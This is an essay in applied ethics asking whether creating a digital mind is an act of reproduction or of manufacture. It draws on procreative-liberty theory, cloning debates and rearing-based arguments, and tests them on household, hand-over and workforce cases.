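# Reproduction versus manufacture in the creation of digital minds

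## What is at stake in calling a creation reproduction

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware and whose interests matter morally for their own sake. If people learn to make such minds, governments will have to decide what kind of act creating one is. Adults in liberal countries may have a child without asking permission, while a company that makes cars or medicines must meet a regulator's standards before selling them. Creating a digital mind resembles both having a child and making a product, and the rules would depend a good deal on which comparison lawmakers start from.

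The moral half of the definition is mainly what separates digital minds from other software. A chess program also runs on computer hardware, but nobody wrongs it by deleting it. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider machines with conscious experiences, desires and a capacity for reasoning, which would matter in their own right and not merely as tools. Writers disagree about where to draw the line. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, reserve the term "digital mind" for computer systems capable of subjective experience. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, uses outward signs such as stable goals, a coherent personality and an ability to learn, because these are easier to check than consciousness.

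No agreed example of a digital mind exists yet, and Shiller calls digital minds "for now, largely hypothetical". In his view, today's AI systems deserve moral concern only if most mainstream theories of morality or cognition are wrong, or if the systems satisfy those theories in some non-obvious way. When Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters in early 2025, the median respondent gave a 4.5% chance that a digital mind would exist by 2025, 20% by 2030 and 50% by 2050. Caviola and Saad warn that these figures may be too high because their sample probably leans towards people who already took the subject seriously.

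There are at least three ways to make a digital mind. Developers could train it, as they train current AI systems, by running a learning procedure over large amounts of data until the system behaves as they want. The survey's respondents thought the first digital mind would most likely arise this way. Engineers could also derive a mind from a human brain by simulating the brain's workings in software. The same respondents considered this the kind of system most likely to support experience in principle. Once one digital mind exists, anyone with the file and enough hardware can copy it. Shulman and Bostrom contrast the speed of copying with the nine months that a human baby takes.

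Copying also makes it hard to say how many minds there are. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy would be a new person or another instance of the person copied. Shiller raises the same problem with a different case, in which one model on one cluster of chips might hold conversations as a hundred different virtual friends. In what follows, "creator" means whoever decides that a particular mind will exist and brings it into existence. The term implies neither a parent nor a manufacturer.

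### The freedom to have children

Procreative liberty is the freedom to have or avoid having children, and those who would restrict it must justify doing so. The American legal scholar John Robertson, who ties this freedom to the value of rearing children, treats it as a presumptive right. In *Assisting Reproduction, Choosing Genes, and the Scope of Reproductive Freedom*, Robertson (2008) writes that, like most liberties, it holds unless the interests on the other side are weighty enough. A state with good enough reasons can therefore infringe the liberty without violating it.

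The liberty to procreate has a short legal history. The US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation in *Buck v. Bell* in 1927. In 1942, in *Skinner v. Oklahoma*, a case about sterilising repeat offenders, it counted procreation among the basic civil rights. Most of its later decisions concerned avoiding having children, through contraception and abortion. Robertson concedes that the doctrine on having children by new technical means rests on judges' passing remarks and on inferences from the two sterilisation cases. Extending the liberty to digital minds would therefore rely on a part of the doctrine that already has little support.

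International law has a parallel in the right to found a family. Under Article 16 of the United Nations' *Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (1948), men and women of full age "have the right to marry and to found a family", and the article's last paragraph describes the family as the "natural and fundamental group unit of society". Utrecht University's *Article 16* explains that people at the time considered marriage the condition for having children. The right belongs to men and women, so a company would have difficulty invoking it. But Article 16 of the Declaration does not define founding a family, so a person who makes a mind and brings it up at home could at least argue that they have done so. Article 29 permits legal limits on the right to protect the rights of others, public order or the general welfare.

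How much of this carries over to digital minds depends on why people have procreative freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation* (2012) sets out two grounds for it. One is control over one's own body and over certain important decisions, which is why forced sterilisation and forced abortion are such grave wrongs. The other is people's strong interest in creating a child, giving birth and being a parent. Digital minds are made with computers, so a rule against making them does not interfere with anyone's womb or gametes. The bodily argument, arguably the most secure part of the case for procreative liberty, therefore does not apply. The appeals to important personal decisions and to the wish for offspring remain, but a firm cannot easily make either.

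The encyclopedia entry also distinguishes between a negative right to be free from coercive interference and a positive right to receive help. Only the negative right is at issue here, so nobody has to claim that the state should supply free computing power to would-be creators.

### What the label changes

Suppose a state requires a licence to create a digital mind. This example is hypothetical, and Caviola and Saad knew of no government with a plan for digital minds when they wrote, but it shows why it matters whether we call creating one reproduction.

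If creation is reproduction, the scheme is a parental licence, and the applicant is presumed free to proceed. Philosophers have proposed such licences for human parents, mostly to prevent abuse and neglect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of the idea would have to show that they can predict accurately enough who will mistreat a child, that licensing does not violate the rights of prospective parents, and that it can be enforced. Adoption agencies examine applicants' finances, health and family history, but couples who conceive a child generally face no such checks.

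If creating a digital mind is manufacture, meaning making a thing to a specification for one's own or a buyer's use, anyone who applies to create one has to satisfy the regulator first. Few people think that a safety standard for kettles infringes a basic liberty. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the problems that very rapid AI progress could bring, makes proposals that would fit easily into a product code. One is that sentient digital minds should be able to express their interests freely and accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons, and express a wish to leave their circumstances. Another is a ban on attempts to simulate a living person without that person's consent. These are design requirements if digital minds are products, but if they are offspring, the same proposals are rules about what kind of child someone may have, and the state would need to defend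 each of them.

Even if creating a digital mind counts as reproduction, a government could probably defend some restrictions on it. A requirement that a mind be able to refuse abusive tasks protects the mind itself, and protecting offspring is a familiar reason for limiting what parents may do. The label therefore determines who has to make the case, though not the outcome of every application. This matters most where the evidence is poor. If no expert can say whether a mind built to a new design would suffer, a presumption of freedom means the applicant gets the licence, because officials cannot show harm. Under product rules that demand proof of safety, the applicant has to wait until somebody can show that there would be no harm. Such cases would not be rare, because people dispute whether digital minds can have experiences at all.

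One old objection to parental licences is somewhat weaker for digital minds. Enforcing licences against human parents could mean compulsory sterilisation, or taking children away and so punishing the children the scheme was meant to help. An inspector can avoid both by stopping a training run before any mind exists. Once the mind exists, the objection applies again, because confiscating or deleting it might be worse for it than leaving it with an unlicensed creator.

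Officials already treat the same physical act differently depending on its purpose. Robertson noted in 2008 that California and Massachusetts prohibited paying women for eggs for stem cell research, while payment for eggs to help infertile couples was legal, even though the retrieval is the same. He thought the difference inconsistent, but he also concluded from embryo research that not everything involving the reproductive apparatus is an exercise of reproductive liberty. Deciding whether to call the creation of a digital mind reproduction determines whether it falls within that liberty, but not whether other interests outweigh the liberty.

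### Begetting, bearing and rearing

The scope is difficult to settle partly because "having a child" covers several activities. Begetting is supplying what the child comes from, which for humans is sperm and egg. Bearing is carrying the child to birth. Rearing is bringing it up. In most families the same two people do all of this, so the question of which part the law protects seldom arises.

Assisted reproduction can divide begetting, bearing and rearing among different people. *Reproductive Rights and Reproductive Technology in 2030* (Robertson, 2011) opens with a scenario in which two married men, Larry and David, want a child. Larry's sister Marge donates eggs, David provides the sperm, and a woman named Janice is to carry the pregnancy. Larry will rear the child but contributes nothing biological himself. Adoptive parents also rear children whom others begot and bore. Courts have had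 to adapt. In 2007 the Ontario Court of Appeal recognised three legal parents for one child, a lesbian couple and their sperm donor.

The biological roles have rough counterparts in the creation of a digital mind. Supplying the material from which the mind derives, whether a training set, the file of an earlier mind or a brain scan, is something like begetting. Running the hardware on which it takes shape is only weakly like bearing, since a data centre operator goes through nothing comparable to pregnancy. The people in these roles may never meet. For example, a volunteer could give a brain scan to a laboratory, which rents machines from a cloud company to build a mind that a third party ordered. Who could claim procreative liberty would then depend on whether it attaches to begetting or to rearing, a question that seldom arises in human families. If it attaches to begetting, the volunteer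 or the laboratory might claim it, but if it attaches to rearing, perhaps nobody in the chain can.

### Three cases

Three imagined cases make the disagreement easier to follow.

In the household case, a person makes one mind and raises it. A retired teacher, for example, might train a system at home, talk with it every day, and intend to look after it until it can manage its own affairs.

In the hand-over case, a person chooses a mind's design, creates it, and hands it over to a couple who have agreed to raise it. The case leaves open whether they pay her or she does it as a favour, because some objections depend on payment, as they do under the laws against selling children.

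In the workforce case, a firm makes one mind, copies it 10,000 times and hires the copies out. Customers pay for the work, and the firm keeps control of the copies.

| Feature | Household | Hand-over | Workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to rear | The creator has it | Only the recipients have it | Nobody has it |
| Purpose | To have and bring up offspring | To give others a mind to bring up | To supply labour |
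| Transfer for a price | No transfer | Transfer, with or without payment | Hire for a fee, with no change of owner |
| Control over design | Extensive | Extensive, perhaps to the recipients' wishes | Extensive, to suit the work |
| Number | One | One | One original and 10,000 copies |

The household and the firm differ on every row except control over design, where both differ from ordinary conception. Prospective parents who use embryo screening mostly choose among the embryos they have, while the creator of a digital mind might choose what the mind wants. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a mind that wants a particular red button to be pressed at least once. The retired teacher could build such a mind as well as any company could, so a rule that treated detailed design as the mark of manufacture would count her as a manufacturer too.

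Purpose separates reproduction from manufacture less cleanly than the table suggests. Some parents conceive a child partly so that it can donate stem cells to a sick brother or sister. Philosophers disagree about whether that is a proper use of the capacity to procreate, but the parents may still love and raise the child, so a useful purpose hardly proves that an act belongs with manufacture. In the workforce case, the copies are created only to be used. If they are persons, a firm's controlling them and hiring them out is also uncomfortably close to the slavery and servitude that Article 4 of the Universal Declaration prohibits.

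The firm's 10,000 copies might at first count as one person in many places, which is one of the readings Shulman and Bostrom leave open. After a few months of doing different work for different customers, the copies would have different memories, and that reading would be harder to defend.

Real creators would mix these features. A firm could pay staff to bring up every mind it makes, and a hobbyist could make forty at home and neglect them all. Caviola and Saad's respondents expected companies to lead production in the first decade, so the workforce case is a better guide to the likely future than the household case. Their median guess was that only 10% of digital minds would be designed for social contact with people. Shiller, who counts by outward traits, expects virtual friends, personal secretaries and game characters to be the largest group in the median case. A virtual friend falls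 between the workforce and household cases, because someone buys it and takes it home, and may mean to care for it or only to use it. All three cases also assume that somebody meant to make a mind, but the survey's respondents were divided over whether digital minds would be created on purpose or as by-products of other work.

There are four views on what makes creating a digital mind reproduction, or makes it acceptable even if it is not, and they lead to different conclusions about the cases. One is that creating a mind is reproduction whatever the creator plans to do next, so even the firm starts with a presumption in its favour. Another is that reproduction is protected for the sake of rearing, so the protection covers the household, may cover the hand-over and does not cover the firm. Opponents of commodification (treating something as an item with a price that people may own, exchange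 and replace) hold that nobody should make persons as products, even for buyers who would treat them well. Defenders of designed servants hold that a creator may make an artificial person (a digital mind with the moral status of a typical adult human) to serve, at least if that person wants the work and has a good life doing it.

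## The view that creating a mind is reproduction in itself

On the simplest view, anyone who brings a new mind into existence has reproduced, whether they go on to raise it, give it away or put it to work. People already talk about human births this way. A woman who has a baby intending to place it for adoption has reproduced, and so has a man who fathers a child by accident.

Motives matter little in the human case either. In *Cloning Human Beings*, a paper for the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission, the philosopher Dan Brock lists poor reasons for having children, such as wanting a companion to play with like a doll or hoping to qualify for public benefits. Governments do not ask about such reasons before a couple conceives. A defender of the simple view can fairly ask why governments should question the motives of someone who makes a digital mind.

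A baby is clearly its parents' offspring because it comes from their bodies. Since a digital mind doesn't come from its makers' bodies, defenders of this view have to explain why making one is reproduction at all.

### Descendants without genes

One explanation is that reproduction means passing on something of oneself, and that genes are only one way to do so. The best-known version is in *Mind Children* (1988), by the roboticist Hans Moravec. He argued that humans depend on both their genes and a fast-growing body of culture, which they store in their nervous systems, libraries and computers. Machines that could think and act like people, he argued, could carry on this culture and build their own successors, "without us, and without the genes that built us". Moravec called these machines humanity's "artificial progeny".

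He also thought that genes leave out much of a person. They usually survive a person's death, reshuffled among children and other relatives, but much of what the person learned is lost. For example, a retired teacher's way of explaining fractions is not in her DNA. If people value offspring as a continuation of themselves, a machine that had absorbed the teacher's knowledge and habits might continue more of her than a child would.

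One might object that teachers and novelists pass on ideas without reproducing. A defender of the view can fairly reply that a teacher's pupils already exist, whereas the maker of a digital mind creates the individual who receives the ideas.

A more serious difficulty is that Moravec was writing about what humanity as a whole passes on, while procreative liberty belongs to individuals. Human culture could survive in machines without any particular engineer having had a child. His claim is also conditional. AbeBooks, in its description of his later book *Robot*, quotes him as calling intelligent machines "children of our minds" on the assumption that they will acquire human abilities and values. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a mind that wants a red button pressed, which might share hardly any of its maker's values. If minds counted as offspring because they inherited human abilities and values,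 only some digital minds would qualify, but the simple view is supposed to cover them all.

### Cloning as a precedent

Human cloning supports the same conclusion more directly. Brock wrote after scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. They used a method that replaces the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of an adult's cell, so the embryo develops with the adult's genes. The method requires no sperm and no conception in the usual sense.

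Brock nevertheless placed human cloning under reproductive freedom, because it is a means of reproduction "in the most literal sense". He reasoned that people have a right to reproduce as well as a right not to, and that the right to reproduce covers artificial methods such as in vitro fertilisation when a willing provider offers them. Critics replied that cloning was entirely new and closer to manufacturing humans than to reproduction. Brock answered that newness does not exclude a method from the right, so only some other bad feature, such as an effect on human dignity, could exclude cloning. He concluded that there is a serious presumption in favour of access to cloning, though conflicting rights or serious enough harms could override it.

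Brock's point about newness applies equally well to digital minds, but the rest of his argument is harder to transfer. A cloned child would be a human baby whom a woman had carried. Brock also thought the case for any method of reproduction was strongest where people could not procreate without it. Cloning could sometimes be a person's only way to have a biologically related child, but a digital mind cannot be biologically related to its creator.

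Brock also gave less weight to choosing what kind of child to have than to reproductive choices that mainly affect the parents. He held that the more a choice fixes another person's nature, the more that person's interests should count. Someone who clones an adult chooses the child's genome, but upbringing and the child's later decisions shape much of who the child becomes. By contrast, the maker of a digital mind might choose what that mind wants. So even if Brock's presumption extends to digital minds, his own reasoning would make it weak.

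### What could stand in for a genetic tie

Even cloning probably does not give people the tie to a child that they want. *Cloning, Parenthood, and Genetic Relatedness* (Sparrow 2006) considers an infertile couple who clone one partner. The child has all of that partner's genes, but identical twins also share all their genes, and neither is the other's parent. Sparrow argues that if the clone has genetic parents, they are the mother and father of the person cloned, and he imagines them suing for custody.

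He thinks relatedness depends on the causal history through which two people came to share genes, not on how much information they share. A brother is about as similar to you genetically as a son is, and a stranger might by chance carry more of your genes than your own child does. Before cloning, the history behind shared genes always involved someone conceiving a child.

Suppose a company trains a mind on the writing of millions of people. If parenthood depends on shared content, those writers are the mind's parents, each to a tiny degree, and the developer who ran the training may not be a parent at all. The result is much the same if parenthood depends on causal history, because the writers' books helped shape the mind. Yet the writers did nothing in order to become parents. Sparrow suspects that most of us would object if we learned that someone had secretly cloned us and that we now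 had a child to support. A novelist whose books were used to train a mind could make the same complaint.

The view that creating a mind is reproduction is not much stronger when people contribute willingly. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company called OpenMind that builds a mind, Emma, from the brain scans of thousands of eager volunteers. Many of her initial settings are averages across their brains. If there were 2,000 volunteers and each counted equally, each would account for 0.05% of an average, roughly the share of your genes that comes from an ancestor eleven generations back. The volunteers might therefore count as Emma's ancestors, but it is a stretch to call them her parents.

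An exact copy of its maker has the opposite problem, because inheriting everything from her makes it less like her child than inheriting only a part would. The Guardian's *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (2026) opens with a guest's account of a Silicon Valley dinner where the host told a group of AI workers that they were the last generation who would need to think about procreating biologically, because they could upload their consciousness instead. But if an upload is the same person as the original, nobody new exists, and the original has prolonged her life or duplicated herself without reproducing. If the upload is somebody new, Sparrow's reasoning implies that it is more like her twin than her daughter. Her parents would have an even stronger claim to be its parents than to be a clone's, since it would remember growing up in their house.

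According to Sparrow, people who defend cloning are left arguing that a couple are the clone's parents because they intended to bring it into existence and raise it as theirs. He thinks this undermines the case for cloning, since couples who adopt or use a surrogate have the same intention and can become parents without cloning.

The appeal to intention raises a different problem for the simple view. If the creator must intend to raise the mind, then rearing is what makes the act reproduction, and the defender has conceded the point to Robertson, who ties procreative liberty to rearing. If the creator need only intend that the mind exist, then every company that makes minds on purpose meets the condition, and we still have no reason to call what it does reproduction.

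The maker's own work might be a better substitute for genes. A retired teacher who trained a system at home, picking its examples and correcting its mistakes, could reasonably say that the mind takes after her. But much of what it got from her would come from their daily conversations, which are very close to raising it. Such shaping may be the most plausible digital counterpart of a genetic tie, and it favours people who stay involved after the mind exists.

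### The parity argument

The parity argument does not depend on any tie between maker and mind. In *Anti-natalism and the Creation of Artificial Minds*, Chomanski (2021) examines three arguments that people should not create potentially conscious AI. He argues that each, applied consistently, would also make human procreation morally problematic. Most people reject anti-natalism, the view that people should not have children. If they are right, something must be wrong with the three arguments.

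The argument from consent is a good example of how this can happen. Philosophers usually direct it at human parents, and *On the Consent-Based Argument for Anti-Natalism* sets out that version. Against machines it would go as follows:

1. It is wrong to impose serious and lasting harm on someone without their consent, unless this saves them from a greater harm.
2. A conscious machine will undergo serious and lasting harm during its existence.
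3. Nobody can obtain its consent before it exists.
4. If nobody creates it, there is no one who suffers a greater harm, so creating it saves it from nothing.
5. Therefore it is wrong to create a conscious machine.

The same argument can be made about having children. Children go through illness and grief, they cannot consent to being conceived, and conceiving them does not rescue them from anything worse. The argument's first step doesn't mention machines, so it applies to parents unchanged. Anyone who thinks it is fine to have children has to reject or qualify one of the steps, and unless that change applies only to children, the argument against machines fails too.

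Lang offers a qualification that does apply only to children. Parents can reasonably expect that their child will later endorse having been created, without being deluded, but people who create sentient AI cannot. How convincing this is depends on the kind of mind. A faithful simulation of a human brain, in decent conditions, might be about as likely as a human child to be glad it exists. But the maker of a mind with a new design might have trained it to sound glad, which would make its endorsement poor evidence. Caviola and Saad's respondents expected the first digital minds to be trained systems, so Lang's distinction probably holds in the earliest cases.

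Some objections to conscious machines do not apply to parents, so an opponent of digital minds can raise them without criticising human reproduction. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness (2025)* reviews the case for a worldwide moratorium, which the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for in 2021. He worried that people might create artificial minds in enormous numbers without being able to tell whether they suffer, and so cause a "suffering explosion". Parents can have only a small number of children, and they know from their own lives roughly what a human life is like.

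The comparison can also favour machines. Chomanski argues that even anti-natalists can accept the creation of some artificial minds. This could be true, for example, if a designer managed to leave out the capacity for serious suffering, because the second step above would then be false of the machine but still true of a child. Gould (2021), in *Future minds and a new challenge to anti-natalism*, considers whether humanity might have an obligation to avoid extinction until new kinds of minds have emerged, and argues that anti-natalists should revise some of their best-known claims.

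Parity shows at most that creating a digital mind can be as acceptable as having a child, not that the two are the same kind of act. Adopting a child is just as acceptable, and it isn't reproduction. The argument does support a more modest conclusion about policy. Children don't consent to being created either, so a government that lets people have them cannot consistently ban the creation of digital minds for lack of consent alone.

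### Ten thousand acts of reproduction

The main objection to the simple view comes from the workforce case, in which a firm makes 10,000 copies of a mind and hires them out. If every copy is a new mind, the firm has reproduced 10,000 times, with a presumption in its favour each time. It seems absurd that a liberty courts developed partly in response to forced sterilisation should protect a business that hires out workers.

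Bradley and Saad describe a similar firm, OpenMind, in their story about Emma. OpenMind tests copies of her for about 10 billion subjective years and then releases her to a backlog of customers, with special editions for militaries. Bradley and Saad argue that creating her differs from ordinary procreation because OpenMind wants her for her usefulness, has no plan to love her, and can foresee that it will harm her, mostly for other people's benefit. A defender of the simple view can accept all of this and say that OpenMind reproduced and was wrong to do so.

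Another of their reasons is harder for this view to answer. A company has no welfare of its own, so creating Emma cannot enrich its life in the way that raising children enriches a person's. If procreative liberty exists to protect that interest, a company doesn't have the liberty, even if its act counts as reproduction. But this argument would not apply to a rich individual who made 10,000 minds in her own name.

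The defender's best reply is that governments may restrict a protected act when they have good reason. Brock took this position on cloning, which he placed within reproductive freedom. He saw grounds for limiting how many clones people could make from one individual. Clones could find it distressing that they might run into an identical twin on any street corner, and large numbers of clones might encourage the public to value people only for their useful qualities. He also wanted a law against selling embryos and regulations against anything like Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where society engineers people to do menial work and be happy doing it. Similar rules for digital minds would prohibit most of what the firm does.

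Brock's restrictions answer the objection that the simple view would let the firm do whatever it likes, but they make the view less distinctive. They depend on number, sale and purpose, which are much the same features that lead people to call the workforce case manufacture. The practical difference is the burden of proof. This could matter a good deal, because Brock thought most of the moral reasons against cloning were too speculative to support a complete ban, and the harms to digital minds are even more speculative.

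Firms might not want the creation of a mind to count as reproduction. As Sparrow points out, many jurisdictions let people claim child support from a father even if he went to great lengths to avoid conceiving. If lawmakers treated the creation of a mind in the same way, a firm that made 10,000 copies of one could owe support to all of them, even if it had only wanted workers.

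## The view that reproduction is protected for the sake of rearing

Some people think that the law protects reproduction because it leads to rearing. They hold that adults are free to have children because bringing up a child is one of the most important things most people ever do, and a state that stopped someone from conceiving would usually take that away from her. A firm that copies one mind 10,000 times and hires out the copies is less of a problem for this view than for the view that making a mind is enough to count as reproducing. The firm does not plan to bring anyone up, so a ban would cost it money but not deprive it of parenthood.

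The rearing condition is the claim that creating a child is protected as reproduction only if someone intends to rear the child. People who accept it can disagree about who must have this intention and whether a sincere intention is enough.

### How far Robertson tied reproduction to rearing

Robertson moved towards the rearing condition over the years without quite adopting it. His book *Children of Choice* (1994) starts with a biological definition of procreation. According to Rorty's handout for a philosophy class, Robertson used "procreative liberty" to refer to genetic or gestational reproduction and did not count rearing a child as procreation. On that definition, a man who fathers a child and disappears has procreated, but the couple who adopt the child have not.

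Robertson's reason for valuing procreation was grander than the definition. Roberts (1995), in *Social Justice, Procreative Liberty, and the Limits of Liberal Theory*, a critical review of the book, quotes him as calling control over reproduction "central to personal identity, to dignity, and to the meaning of one's life". The quotation doesn't mention rearing, but Robertson probably assumed that most people who procreate go on to be parents, since few people would find the meaning of their lives in passing on their genes to a child raised by strangers.

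Six years later, Robertson (2000) gave rearing a bigger role in *Why Human Reproductive Cloning Should Not in All Cases Be Prohibited*. He distinguished couples who need cloning from couples who merely want it. If a husband produces no sperm, for example, doctors could clone him using one of his wife's eggs and she could carry the child, so both would have a biological tie to it. Robertson thought the presumptive right to have children covered such couples, along with carriers of grave inherited diseases such as Tay-Sachs. A fertile couple who insisted on cloning would be asking for the further power to choose a child's whole genome. He thought it too early to say whether anyone has a right to that.

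Robertson concluded that the law recognises a couple's interest in having "biologically and genetically related offspring to rear". If cloning ever became safe, he also wanted to settle in advance who would have the main responsibility for rearing the child. When critics worried that parents would force a clone to live like its original, he replied that parents mostly care about their children's well-being. That reply works only if the people who order a clone intend to be its parents. It does not cover one of the frightening figures he mentions, an entrepreneur who secretly clones a celebrity and sells the embryo to the highest bidder.

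By 2008 Robertson had made rearing part of his stated reason for the right. He wrote that the right to have or avoid offspring deserves protection "because of the experiences of rearing and reproduction it makes possible", but he did not say whether either experience would be enough alone. He excluded some uses of reproductive technology from the liberty altogether, such as cloning by fertile people or altering a child's genes "on a lark". In his view, a choice qualifies only if it has some plausible connection with how society understands reproduction and why it matters.

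Robertson apparently changed his mind about cloning, since Rorty lists it among the things the liberty did not justify in the 1994 book. There is less evidence that he changed his mind about rearing. In the 2000 paper he refers readers to the book, and to a longer 1998 article on cloning, for the full argument, so he evidently thought the paper was consistent with them. The book defines what counts as procreation, and the later passages are about why people value it. Someone can consistently hold that procreation is biological and that it matters mainly because of the rearing that usually follows. On that view, the liberty is weaker where nobody will rear the child, but it does not necessarily disappear.

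This does little to protect the retired teacher who trains a mind at home and raises it. She passes on no genes and carries no pregnancy, so by the 1994 definition she hasn't procreated. The infertile couple in the 2000 paper have a biological tie to the child and intend to rear it, but the teacher, like an adoptive mother, has no such tie and only rears. To protect her, a defender has to keep Robertson's reason for protecting reproduction but drop his definition of it. His 2008 test leaves some room for that, although in the same article he declined to discuss even artificial wombs, which he thought too remote from clinical practice.

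### Donors who will not rear

Gamete donors, who supply eggs or sperm for others to use, have genetic children they never expect to raise. If the rearing condition is right, it is hard to explain why their reproduction is protected.

Robertson did not settle whether his core view of reproduction covers donors who do not intend to rear, as Roberts noted in 1995. In 2008 he used a footnote to set aside the egg donor's own right to reproduce. He argued instead that a ban on paying donors would violate the reproductive autonomy of the infertile couples who need the eggs. Rorty found a similar pattern in Robertson's 1994 book, where donors and surrogates have limited interests and rights while recipients have strong reproductive interests.

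So the donor may not need a procreative right of her own. She can act under the recipients' right, much as a printer is protected by an author's freedom of speech. This protection depends on there being recipients. A man who asked a clinic to use his sperm to produce a child for nobody in particular could not claim it, because he would not be helping any couple become parents.

In the hand-over case, a woman designs and creates a mind for a couple who have agreed to raise it. This fits the pattern well, since she is in the donor's position and they are in the recipients'. If the couple withdraw before she starts training the mind, she loses her claim to go ahead unless she finds someone else to raise the mind or decides to raise it herself.

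Courts have sometimes made a sperm donor's parental rights depend partly on whether another man was acting as the father. Roberts observed that they had been willing to grant donors these rights when no other man filled that role, for example where the mother was unmarried or a lesbian. She attributed this to the law's attachment to the conventional nuclear family, a less flattering explanation than concern for rearing.

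### A plan for the child

The philosopher Onora O'Neill stated a rearing condition openly in her 1979 essay *Begetting, Bearing, and Rearing*. Set out in steps, her argument runs roughly like this:

1. A child needs someone to bring it up adequately.
2. People who beget or bear a child bring about that need.
3. Nobody has a right to bring about such a need without having or making a feasible plan for meeting it.
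4. Therefore the right to beget or bear a child depends on having or making a feasible plan for its adequate rearing, whether by the begetters and bearers themselves or by willing others.

O'Neill requires a feasible plan for raising the child. Someone who sincerely means to raise forty children but cannot feed them does not have one. The people who have the child need not raise it themselves, so a pregnant woman who arranges an adoption meets the condition.

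One objection is that many parents never planned anything. If accidental pregnancies fall outside the right to procreate, the right is much narrower than most people suppose. The words "or making" partly answer this objection, because a couple surprised by a pregnancy usually have months to work out how they will cope. People fail O'Neill's test only if they make no arrangements for the child's upbringing.

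The argument rests on the child's need, not on what parents get out of parenthood, so whether it applies depends on what sort of mind someone creates. If a digital mind could begin existence as a competent adult, O'Neill's opening premise would be false of it, and the lack of a plan to rear it would no longer count against its maker.

### The goods of being a parent

In 2020 the philosopher Tim Meijers reached a similar condition by considering parents' interests. He imagined two dictators. One, otherwise benevolent, places all newborns in state orphanages without using force, so nobody can be a parent. The other bans red socks. Both bans look arbitrary, but the ban on families is far worse, and Meijers thinks it would be worse for the adults as well as the children.

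To explain why, he drew on Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, two philosophers who hold that people have a strong interest in being parents. They argue that no other relationship combines the same features. Children don't choose to be in it, and the parent makes decisions for the child's own good and inevitably shapes the child's values in doing so. The child loves the parent spontaneously and without conditions. People who raise a child well learn things about themselves and develop capacities that would otherwise go unused. But the right that Brighouse and Swift derive from this belongs only to people who are good enough parents, and includes only the powers a parent needs.

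This is an argument for a right to parent, and Meijers saw that it does not yet give anyone a right to procreate. Suppose that babies came from factories. We would have good reason to distribute them widely among willing and capable adults, but no reason to let each adult make her own. His argument therefore needs a further step about the world as it is:

1. People have a weighty interest in the goods of parenthood.
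2. That interest supports a right to parent for those who are willing and good enough at it.
3. Babies do not come from factories, and adoption is scarce, expensive and restricted, so for many people procreating is the only way to become a parent.
4. Therefore people have a weighty interest in procreating when it is a necessary step to the goods of parenthood, for themselves or for somebody else.
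5. If no suitable person intends to rear the child, procreating is not a step to anyone's parenthood.
6. Therefore, in that case, this argument gives no support to a right to procreate.

Critics can object that people can find goods similar to those of parenthood elsewhere, such as in teaching or close friendship. Meijers replied that access to parenthood would still matter, because these goods are important and parenthood is a widely available source of them. He compared it with access to jobs, which bring income, self-respect and responsibility, and which a just society therefore distributes with some care. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the interest in parenthood less special than Brighouse and Swift think it is.

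The claim about adoption is more vulnerable, and Meijers accepted that easier adoption would weaken his case. His two supporting reasons for spreading the freedom to procreate widely were that it is probably wrong to take a baby from the woman who carried it and give it to someone else, and that people want biological offspring, which counts for something even if it is only a preference. Neither reason applies to the maker of a digital mind, because nobody carried the mind and it is nobody's biological offspring.

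The baby factory example separates two rights that usually go together, the right to make a child and the right to raise one. For digital minds, such a factory could be an ordinary business that makes young minds and places them with families who want to raise them. The retired teacher could then have all the goods of parenthood without training a mind herself, so her interest in those goods would support a right to raise a mind but not a right to make one. Her claim is stronger before such companies exist, since making a digital mind may be the only way to become the parent of one. Even then, the state could answer that the argument protects access to parenthood in general. If she could adopt or foster a human child instead, she would have to show that raising a digital mind offers her something that raising a human child could not.

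Meijers also held that the argument is much stronger for a first child than for later ones. Someone with one healthy child already has a parental relationship, so although a second child may enrich her life, other considerations can override her claim more easily. The same reasoning would apply to a teacher who has already brought up three children of her own and wants to create a digital mind. Her claim would be weaker because the digital mind would be her fourth child, even though it might mean a great deal to her.

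Meijers gave one more ground, which resembles Moravec's idea that offspring continue their makers. Parents take part in something that will probably outlast them, and nearly everyone can do this, whereas few people can compose operas or found a science. But Meijers attached a limit that Moravec did not. A child is a separate person with plans of her own, so parents may extend themselves by caring for her, but not by deliberately making her pursue their projects. Ordinary child-rearing tends to respect this limit because children resist. A creator who could choose a mind's desires in advance might meet no resistance, and would find it harder to appeal to this ground.

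### What the firm loses, and what it keeps

Meijers showed that one reason for protecting procreation does not apply when nobody will rear the child. There may be other reasons to protect it, and even if there are none, it does not follow that procreating in such a case is wrong.

Human reproduction can usually be defended for another reason, which is the right to control one's own body. A pregnant woman who has made no plans for her baby keeps this right, so the state may not force her to have an abortion. A firm that creates digital minds can't appeal to it and has only whatever freedom people have to run a business.

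A firm that fails the rearing condition loses the presumption in its favour and is subject to ordinary regulation, but this does not show that it acts wrongly. Opening a restaurant is not an exercise of procreative liberty either, or of any liberty of comparable weight, and nobody concludes that restaurants are wrong. To show that the firm acts wrongly would take a separate argument, about harm to the copies or about making persons for sale and use.

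O'Neill's condition comes somewhat closer to showing that the creator does wrong. If a mind needs care and its creator has arranged none, the mind will suffer neglect, and neglecting someone whose need you created is a serious wrong. But the wrong lies in the neglect, so this part of the complaint would not apply to a firm that kept its copies in good condition and gave them company, even if it had no intention of rearing them.

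### Whether the creator has to do it

How this view applies to the three cases depends largely on whether the creator must do the rearing or whether it is enough that somebody will.

| Case | If the creator must rear the mind | If it is enough that somebody suitable will |
|---|---|---|
| Household | Condition met | Condition met |
| Hand-over | Condition not met | Condition met, provided the couple are willing and able |
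| Workforce | Condition not met | Condition not met, unless the copies go to people who will bring them up |

If creators had a strict duty to rear their children themselves, sperm and egg donors would violate it, and so would a woman who places her baby for adoption, even with excellent parents. Yet most people admire at least some of these acts. The requirement that somebody will rear the child fits existing practice much better, and both O'Neill and Meijers accept this weaker requirement.

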